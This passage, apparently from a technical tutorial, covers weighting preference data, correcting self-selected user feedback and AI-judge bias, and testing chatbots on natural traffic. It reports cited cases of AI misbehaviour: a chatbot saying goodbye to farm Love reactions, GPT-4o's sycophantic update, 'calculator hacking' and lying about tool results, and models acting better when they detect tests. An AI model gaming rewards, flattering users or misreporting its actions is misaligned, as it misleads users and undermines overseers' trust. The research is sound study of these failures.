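Preference training is often short. Sana and colleagues' rater-weighted DPO run used each pair only twice, so the effect of its weights had probably not faded. But training accuracy is a better guide than the number of passes, because a model with billions of parameters may memorize labels faster than BERT did. Byrd and Lipton's differently weighted models began to converge only long after they had fit every training label, so a reward model that still gets a fifth of its training labels wrong is probably far from that point.

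Contradictory labels can preserve the effect of weights, depending on where the contradictions occur. If several raters judge the same pair and disagree, no reward model can fit all their labels, and the best score difference is the log of the ratio between the total weights on each side. In the earlier example, 64% of raters preferred the casual reply before weighting and 46% after, so the best difference changes from 0.58 to −0.16, and longer training does not reverse this. Xu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for linear models, where the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

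If each rater judges a different pair, a large network can memorize all the labels even though the raters disagree, as with Byrd and Lipton's flipped labels. The effect of the rater weights could then fade. Eckman and colleagues tested their method of copying annotations under more favorable conditions, because each tweet had several labels that could conflict.

Repeated labels help prompt weights less. All the labels on a pair share the same prompt weight, which cancels from the ratio, so prompt weights matter only while the model still has to fit some pairs less well to fit others better.

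Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) provide direct evidence in *Patterning in Practice* that weights can change a large reward model. They estimated how extra weight on each pair in the Skywork preference dataset would affect a 9-billion-parameter reward model's losses on the RM-Bench benchmark. They then chose weights to reduce the model's reliance on length and formatting, and retrained it on the weighted pairs. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard cases, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy cases, where the correct answer does. Overall accuracy barely changed.

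The weights thus moved errors from one kind of pair to another, as they do in a model too simple to get both right. However, Wang and colleagues designed the weights to have a large effect on this benchmark, and survey weights might have a much smaller effect. The experiment also does not show whether the effect would fade with more training passes. To find out, a company could train weighted and unweighted reward models for one, two, five and twenty passes and compare their scores on new prompts.

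### Other ways to shift the errors

**Early stopping** takes no extra compute, but the correction then depends on when training stops. The company can use the weighted loss on held-out pairs to choose when to stop. Under covariate shift, weighting held-out losses gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on the target distribution (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). With crisis pairs at 1% of the total weight, this rule could stop training before the model has learned much about them, so the company should also track the crisis loss separately.

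Regularization can preserve some of the weights' effect. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did this, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, how much the weights matter depends partly on the penalty's strength, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to set it. Zhai and colleagues' result implies that a penalty strong enough to help also worsens the fit to the training data.

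**Changing the loss** could also preserve the effect of weights. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that weights keep their effect in linear classifiers if the loss falls as a power of $\Delta$ instead of exponentially. With a loss of $1/\Delta$ in the example above, the everyday difference would stay 3.9 times the crisis difference however long training lasted. But the scores would no longer be the log-odds of the Bradley-Terry model, and RLHF depends on the scale of the scores.

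One form of **resampling** removes examples. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the predictions shifted toward the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo this. Removing pairs changes the data the model has to fit, so the effect does not fade. To match natural traffic this way, the company would keep all 2,000 everyday training pairs but only 833 writing, 467 programming and 33 crisis pairs. This would discard 58% of the data and leave very little about crises.

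The other form draws pairs repeatedly in proportion to their weights. In 8,000 draws, the company would use about 80 crisis pairs, so a short run resembles training with pairs removed. After 200,000 draws, it would have drawn each crisis pair once on average and each everyday pair 60 times. By then the model has seen most of the dataset, and in the long run the result is the same as with weights.

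**Collecting more data** is the most reliable remedy, because new pairs give the model information that weights cannot. The stratum to expand is the one with the largest weight, here everyday questions. Adding 2,800 everyday pairs would raise the effective sample size for overall traffic from about 4,520 to 8,610. It would also reduce the largest weight from 2.4 to 1.35, so less would depend on whether weighting works. The new pairs would have to be labeled, but everyday prompts are the easiest to find and need no clinicians.

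### Training for the worst plausible mixture

If the company doesn't know its future traffic, it can train for the least favorable mixture within some range, an approach called distributionally robust optimization. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply it to DPO by minimizing the loss of the worst-off group. They raise a group's weight during training as its losses accumulate. They warn that the approach can be too conservative and reduce average performance.

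The method can also give extra weight to pairs that are hard only because raters disagree about them. If raters split 60/40 on writing pairs and 95/5 on crisis pairs, the average loss cannot fall below 0.67 for writing or 0.20 for crises, unless the model memorizes labels. The method would then keep emphasizing writing pairs after the model had learned all it could from them.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, limit how far the mixture can move and add protection against two other shifts. TPO stands for tri-level distributionally robust preference optimization. Its three parts are:

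- **Groups.** The group shares can differ from those in training by at most a chosen total variation distance, the measure of the gap between strata used earlier. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the worst mixture moves 10 points from the groups with the lowest loss to the group with the highest.
- **Prompts.** Small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, chosen to increase the loss, stand in for unfamiliar wording.
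- **Preferences.** Up to a share $\epsilon$ of the labels on each pair may be wrong.

The third part has a simple form. If $m$ is the score difference that the policy implies, the worst-case loss for a pair is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\epsilon\max(m,0).$$

For $\epsilon$ below one half, this is lowest at $m=\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, training moves the difference toward 2.9, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing it. This limits overconfidence but does not by itself preserve the effect of weights, because a policy that can reach 2.9 on every pair would do so under any weights.

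Jian and Yang tested TPO on short texts that express emotions, using preferences from a reward model. They sorted the pairs into six groups, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. In four tests, they gave the groups equal shares, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the preferred emotion from mostly fear to mostly anger, or made all three changes. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the policy ranked correctly, averaged over these tests.

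| Model | DPO, all pairs | TPO, all pairs | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.6 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 87.6 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 84.0 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.3 |

TPO did better than DPO in every comparison, but group weighting contributed little. In the test that changed only the group shares, protecting only against group shifts raised the smaller Qwen model's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8%, a gain well within the variation between runs. It made no difference for the smaller LLaMA model. Protecting only against prompt changes raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy to 80.4%, close to the 81.7% it reached with full TPO.

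One possible reason is that the weights' effect faded, since Zhai and colleagues' theorems cover most robust methods of this kind. Another is the limit on how far the group shares could move from the training shares. Reaching equal shares takes a shift of 32 percentage points, but Jian and Yang tried limits of at most 20. They also chose the settings by average accuracy on data with the training shares, which gives little reason to prefer strong protection.

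The test is also narrow. Changing the preferred emotion lowered DPO's accuracy by only 2 to 4 points for the two smaller models, which suggests that the two criteria agree on most pairs. On general benchmarks, LLaMA-3.2-1B averaged 28.8 with TPO and 28.3 with DPO after one pass over UltraFeedback. TPO added about 15 minutes to that training run, mostly for the prompt changes.

For the company, the center of the range matters as much as the limit. TPO centers its range on the training shares, so with four strata at 25% each, the limit would have to be at least 35 points to include natural traffic. That range would also include mixtures in which 60% of prompts concern crises. Centering the range on the natural shares, with a limit of 10 points, would cap crisis prompts at 11%.

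## Feedback from users who choose to give it

The company could train on ratings from its own users instead of correcting a designed dataset. The conversations would come from real traffic, and the company would not need to recruit raters. Recent traffic can also be a valuable source of prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chat models, describes a live test of two prompt sets for reinforcement learning. Prompts from the latest model's conversations raised engagement among active users by 10.6% compared with prompts from earlier versions' conversations.

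However, few users rate answers, and those who do are not a random sample. The rated conversations can therefore differ from overall traffic in their topics and in how satisfied the users were.

### Who leaves feedback

Suppose that 80% of the chatbot's answers satisfy users, and that 2% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied users leave feedback. Out of 10,000 conversations, 160 get a thumbs up (2% of 8,000) and 160 get a thumbs down (8% of 2,000). Half of the feedback is negative, although only a fifth of the answers are unsatisfactory. Collecting more feedback in the same way would not change this share.

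Comparisons between topics can also be wrong. Suppose these figures describe writing, while programming answers satisfy only 60% of users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate them, at 3%. Programming then gets 60% thumbs up and writing 50%, so programming looks better even though it satisfies a smaller share of users.

The effect on training depends on whether the answer itself affects who responds. In the writing example, the difference in response rates lowers the log-odds of a thumbs up by $\ln 4=1.39$. If this shift is the same for every answer to a prompt, it adds a constant to their scores and does not change the best policy under RLHF. But if a friendly goodbye raises the response rate of satisfied users from 2% to 4%, the share of thumbs up rises from 50% to 67% even if users are no more satisfied, and a reward model would learn to favor friendly goodbyes.

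Something similar happened when Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on Love reactions (heart emojis) from users of Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and these were concentrated in areas such as companionship and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. The team trained a reward model to predict the reactions, counting every message without one as a negative example. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each giving the predicted reactions a different weight, and tested them on live traffic.

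| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The reward model predicted reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in the live reaction rate across ten earlier chatbot versions. But a 28% increase from 0.1% is only 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages, which is little evidence of how other users felt.

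Thumbs-up ratings had similar problems in *CharacterFlywheel*. Users often ignored a clarifying question and rated the final answer, so models trained on the ratings favored long answers over questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied by topic, so a model could predict ratings from the topic instead of the answer. The developers therefore used these predictions only to help rank candidate training responses, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

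### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company believes the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers and policy training can amplify that preference. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had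 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because those users had responded well. It later added such a test and said it would block launches over behavior problems even when user metrics looked good.

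This case shows that a model can do well on user feedback and still behave in ways its developer considers harmful. It does not show how much the ratings contributed, because several changes happened at once and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It also does not show that self-selection was to blame, because ratings from a random sample would reward flattery too if most users enjoy it in the moment.

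### Feedback in users' replies

Users also give feedback in their next message, for example by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 108 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by hand. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. Most of the feedback was negative. Such feedback is far more common than emoji reactions, but it is still self-selected because a user who leaves after the first answer gives none.

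Praise can also be misleading. Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. These larger comparisons relied on GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. On the hand-labeled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

To test whether feedback helps training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts from the logs. Some prompts came from random conversations and others from conversations where the user had complained. When the user had complained, GPT-4o-mini answered either from scratch or after reading the complaint. The researchers then trained two smaller models to imitate 20,000 of these answers. They also trained a version with KTO on the original answers, rewarding those that drew praise and penalizing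 those that drew complaints. The table shows results for WildChat data on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and the harder WildBench. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
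| Complaints, answers from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Selecting prompts that led to complaints had no consistent advantage over selecting prompts at random. Using the content of the complaint raised MT-Bench scores here but lowered WildBench scores. With LMSYS data, it raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score and again lowered both WildBench scores. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests are already clear. An answer written with knowledge of a later complaint includes things the first message did not ask for, so imitating it could teach a model to follow clear instructions less closely.

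### When silence is not dislike

A company can also record actions such as copying an answer. These are easy to collect, but a user may like an answer and have no reason to copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this with a method called ImplicitRM. For each prompt and answer $X$, one network estimates the probability $q(X)$ that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the probability $t(X)$ that the user is inclined to act. A copy requires both:

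$$P(\text{copy}\mid X)=q(X)\,t(X),\qquad P(\text{liked}\mid \text{not copied},X)=\frac{q(X)\,[1-t(X)]}{1-q(X)\,t(X)}.$$

If $q=0.8$ and $t=0.3$, users copy the answer 24% of the time. When they don't copy it, there is still a 74% chance they liked it. ImplicitRM therefore counts an uncopied answer as 74% positive and 26% negative, rather than fully negative. Training alternates between estimating these probabilities and updating the two networks.

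The method assumes that users copy only answers they like and that, for a given prompt and answer, liking is independent of the inclination to act. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But copying data alone cannot guarantee correct estimates, because they determine only the product $q\,t$. A copying rate of 24% could come from an 80% chance of liking and a 30% chance of acting, or the reverse. The two networks also have the same structure and inputs, so the data cannot show which one has learned preference.

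The experiments used three labeled datasets with simulated copying. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The reward model also improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave safe answers to 92.6% of the prompts in the HarmBench safety test. The figure was 83.8% when training counted a lack of feedback as dislike, and 90.6% with the best other method tested.

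These results support treating silence as uncertain, but they don't show that the method works when people copy some kinds of answers more often than others. The simulation marked a random share of the liked answers as copied, so a liked answer's topic did not affect its chance of being copied. In real use, people may copy factual answers far more often than casual conversation, and this possibility was one of the reasons for developing the method.

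### Reweighting feedback by topic

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) estimates what share of all answers is satisfactory, but does not train a chatbot. The method sorts conversations into topics by the meaning of their prompts and counts the ratings in each topic. A hierarchical Bayesian model then estimates satisfaction for each topic, drawing on other topics when that topic has few ratings. The method averages these estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, as in post-stratification.

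This corrects for topics that attract many ratings, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The shares of conversations with a thumbs up and a thumbs down are

$$U=q\,r_+,\qquad D=(1-q)\,r_-.$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. In the writing example, both $U$ and $D$ are 1.6%, which fits any of these explanations:

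| Satisfied users | Response rate, satisfied | Response rate, dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 8% | 2% |

Morandi and Viswanathan choose among such explanations by adding prior assumptions about the response rates. They expect about 7% of satisfied users to respond, and dissatisfied users to respond about 2.5 times as often, but they allow a wide margin around both figures. They tested the method on UltraFeedback, counting an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, and simulated which users left feedback.

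| Estimate | Satisfactory answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 62.5% | – |
| Raw feedback | 26.2% | – |
| Reweighted by topic | 36.4% | 33% to 40% |
| Reweighted, with assumed response rates | 54.8% | 38% to 72% |

In 50 further simulations, the interval that used assumed response rates always contained the true value, while the interval from topic weighting alone never did. But the test favored the full method, because the simulated response rates of satisfied users averaged 7%, the same figure the method assumed. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the full method was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for raw feedback.

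For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the expected $r_+$ to $2U$ and the expected ratio $r_-/r_+$ to $D/U$. Both values come from assuming that half of all users are satisfied, so putting them back into the equations always gives $q=50\%$, even though the true figure in the writing example is 80%. The wide margins allow for other values but do not provide the missing information.

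### What random requests add

The company can obtain that information by asking for feedback in randomly chosen conversations. If 500 users answer and 80% are satisfied, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The company can then work out that 2% of satisfied and 8% of dissatisfied users volunteer feedback, and use these rates to correct later ratings. Random requests also measure how many users like an answer without copying it.

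Without such requests, the company cannot tell from volunteered ratings or copying alone:

- how satisfied the silent users are;
- whether a topic has worse answers or more vocal critics;
- whether a new model pleases more users or just prompts more of them to respond.

The last point means the company should repeat the requests after each major update. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that response rates carry over between models as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. But a model that says goodbye more often could change those rates even with the same buttons.

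Some users will ignore the requests, so the company should report how many reply. If 60% reply and 80% of those are satisfied, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Short requests and reminders can narrow this range. For preference training, the company could show randomly selected users two answers and ask which they prefer, which would produce ordinary preference pairs on natural prompts. For crises, the company would still need a designed sample, and clinicians may be better placed to judge the answers than a person in distress.

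## Testing the trained model on natural traffic

The company kept 500 test prompts from each stratum. To compare its new and old chatbots, it has both chatbots answer every prompt and asks people which answer they prefer. The overall win rate depends on how many prompts come from each stratum, so a balanced test set can mislead the company even if every comparison is accurate.

### Balanced and weighted win rates

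Suppose the results are as follows:

| Stratum | Natural share | New chatbot wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 60% | 45% | 41% to 49% |
| Writing | 25% | 55% | 51% to 59% |
| Programming | 14% | 70% | 66% to 74% |
| Crisis | 1% | 80% | 76% to 84% |

The simple average is 62.5%, with an interval from 60.5% to 64.5%. To estimate the win rate on actual traffic, the company multiplies each stratum's win rate $\hat\theta_s$ by its natural share $q_s$. With $n_s$ comparisons per stratum, the estimate and its standard error are

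$$\hat\theta=\sum_s q_s\hat\theta_s,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_s q_s^2\,\frac{\hat\theta_s(1-\hat\theta_s)}{n_s}}.$$

This gives 51.4%, with an interval from 48.5% to 54.2%. The balanced average suggests a clear improvement, but the company can't tell whether the new chatbot is better on natural traffic. It is worse at everyday questions, which make up most of what users ask.

Balancing the test set was still reasonable. A random sample of 2,000 prompts would narrow the overall margin of error from 2.9 to 2.2 points, but it would contain only about 20 crisis prompts, leaving a margin of about 18 points for that stratum.

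The company should report both averages. The weighted one describes the typical conversation, and the balanced one describes performance when every stratum counts equally. The 11-point gap between them indicates that the gains are concentrated in requests users seldom make. Readers who have the results for each stratum can also apply other weights. If a crisis prompt counts 50 times as much as any other, as in the earlier harm-weighted target, the win rate is 60.8%.

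Published comparisons also depend on the mix of prompts. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations that built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, which were at random, stratified by subject, and in the proportions of each of two existing evaluations. The mix changed models' scores and ranks, and sometimes which model an evaluator would select. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), both the ranking of ten models and its reliability vary with the category of prompt.

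Even prompts from real users may not match a company's own traffic. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), about 30% of the prompts in a dataset from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) concern programming. That is twice the share in the company's own traffic, probably because developers use the site more than other people do.

### When users change their prompts

A live A/B test, which gives the two chatbots to different users, measures something slightly different from a test on fixed prompts, because users may bring different requests to a better model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) separates the performance difference in a live test into two parts. The common-distribution effect is the change in performance on the old model's prompts, and the composition effect is the change due to the new mix of prompts.

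Suppose the old chatbot satisfies users on 60% of programming prompts and 90% of others, and the new one on 70% and 91%. If programming stays at 14% of traffic, overall satisfaction rises from 85.8% to 88.1%. But if the better answers attract more programmers and programming grows to 25% of traffic, overall satisfaction remains at the old chatbot's 85.8%. The live test would then show no gain, although the new chatbot is better at both kinds of request.

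### Correcting an AI judge

Human comparisons are expensive, so the company might have an AI judge compare all the answers and have people label only some of them. Let $\theta$ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new chatbot. The judge's sensitivity, $\mathrm{Se}$, is how often it picks the new chatbot when people do. Its specificity, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is how often it picks the old chatbot when people do. The judge's reported win rate $p$ then gives $\theta$ by the same calculation that estimated the share of harmful prompts from a classifier's flags:

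$$p=\mathrm{Se}\,\theta+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a reported win rate of 60% implies a true rate of 0.4/0.7, or 57.1%. The reported rate can also be too low. With the same judge, it would be 76% if the true rate were 80%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, together with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the judge rates $n$ comparisons, and people label $m_1$ others in which they prefer the new chatbot and $m_0$ in which they prefer the old one, the variance is approximately

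$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

A weak judge makes the estimate less precise because it shrinks the denominator. The denominator is 0.49 here, but it would be 0.04 for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the judge's average error. If the judge's win rate is 2.9 points higher than the human win rate on the human-labeled comparisons, the company subtracts 2.9 points from 60% and also gets 57.1%. The table compares the methods when people label 200 random comparisons and the judge rates 2,000 others.

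| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.0% | ±2.1 |
| 200 human labels alone | 57.1% | ±6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 57.1% | ±7.5 |
| Subtracting the average error | 57.1% | ±5.6 |

The judge-only estimate has a narrow interval, but that interval excludes the true value. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity removes the bias, but the result is slightly less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena data, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

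*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the average error gives a smaller variance in large samples than correcting with sensitivity and specificity. The proof assumes that the human-labeled comparisons are a random subset of those being evaluated.

### Robustness or precision

The company's balanced test set violates that assumption. People prefer the new chatbot in 62.5% of the comparisons in that set, against 51.4% on natural traffic. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before in every stratum, it reports a win rate of 55.9% on natural traffic, which is 4.6 points too high. Its average error on the balanced set is 1.25 points. Subtracting that from the natural-traffic figure gives 54.7%, which is still more than 3 points too high.

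Correcting with sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer, 51.4%, because these rates don't depend on how often the new chatbot wins. Lee and colleagues prefer their method for this reason. They point out that developers often build a labeled set to study a judge's errors and then reuse it on data with different class proportions.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, put more weight on precision. Their method keeps the judge's numerical score instead of reducing it to a yes or no. It fits a curve $f$ that converts a score $S$ into the expected label $Y$, averages the converted scores over all $n$ cases, and adds the average remaining error on the labeled set $L$:

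$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(S_i)+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i-f^{(-i)}(S_i)\big).$$

Here $f^{(-i)}$ is a curve fitted without case $i$. The curve uses the judge's scores, which distinguish low-confidence from near-certain judgments even when both give the same yes-or-no vote.

Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with Lee and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity correction on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. Their method's typical error was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the correction, and its intervals were one-ninth as wide. They then varied the share of wins for the first response in the labeled set while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. Their estimate was 14 points too low when the labeled share was 30% and 14 points too high when it was 70%, while the average bias of Lee and colleagues' method stayed below 0.7 points. When the shares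 matched in this second test, the typical errors were 0.9 points for their method and 3.2 for Lee and colleagues', a smaller gain in precision than in the first comparison.

The two papers therefore agree about when each method works but differ about whether matching class shares are the normal case. A company that oversampled on purpose knows the inclusion probabilities, so it doesn't have to choose between robustness and precision. It can measure the judge's average error in each stratum and weight those errors by the natural shares. In the example, the weighted error is 4.6 points, and correcting for it recovers 51.4%. Landesberg and Narayan's general formula allows for such weights. The correction from sensitivity and specificity is more useful for an old labeled set whose selection nobody recorded.

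### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new data as on the labeled set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a comparison between models can fail when this assumption is false. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, barely better than the 1 expected from guessing, and 1.38 for Qwen.

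| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −12.7 |
| Same sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 |
| Tuned average-error correction, separate for each model | +14.9 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its interval, from −49 to −19, did not reveal the problem. The separate correction got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening the conclusion if they are low or differ substantially between models.

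A judge's accuracy can also depend on the kind of prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that detects unsupported claims about invented people and places. The scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of wording the prompt. It measured a 9.3-point difference between two of the wordings, while a separate AI rater measured a 2.3-point difference. The scorer's measured precision also depended on how the checked cases were chosen. For one wording, 67% of flagged claims were confirmed in a sample with many hard cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample.

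The company should therefore label some comparisons for each new chatbot. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per model, enough to test whether the fitted curve's average error is close to zero. In their experiment, a curve fitted on one model worked for three others but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 31 points out of 100. GPT-5, a stronger AI model, supplied the reference labels, so agreement with people could be lower. If the judge's errors differ by stratum, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each stratum separately before combining them.

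### Replaying recent conversations

Developers can also take test prompts directly from recent traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
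3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and use AI graders to measure how often known kinds occur.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested its method on three releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, but the other predictions were retrospective. Across the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

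The simulation, which used a natural sample, predicted the direction of large changes more accurately than OpenAI's usual test prompts. Those prompts also come from real traffic, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 cases where both methods made a prediction and the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the usual prompts in 7.

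The simulation compared less favorably with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Its advantage was clearer among categories whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prompts and model were then the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as its tools. These environment differences caused most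 of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Between these releases, changes in users' prompts therefore caused less error than flaws in the simulated environment, though prompts could change more for a product with very different abilities.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

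A natural sample still measures rare events poorly. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward, as in the survey design described earlier. The company could replay 10,000 random conversations, about 100 of which would concern crises, and add several hundred more crisis conversations with known inclusion probabilities.

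### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These results suggest that WildChat is useful for finding large differences between models, but provides weak evidence for choosing between similar ones.

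*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the actual rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to tools and multistep tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

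The graders could also read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors in detecting concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. WildChat is therefore a reasonable starting point for testing ordinary conversation but a poor one for testing agents.

### Finding the cause of a disappointing result

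Suppose the new chatbot wins the balanced test, but users like it no better than the old one. The company can look for the cause by changing one part of the process at a time, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Weight the test results by natural shares. If the win rate falls to about 50%, as it does here, the mix of test prompts explains the discrepancy.
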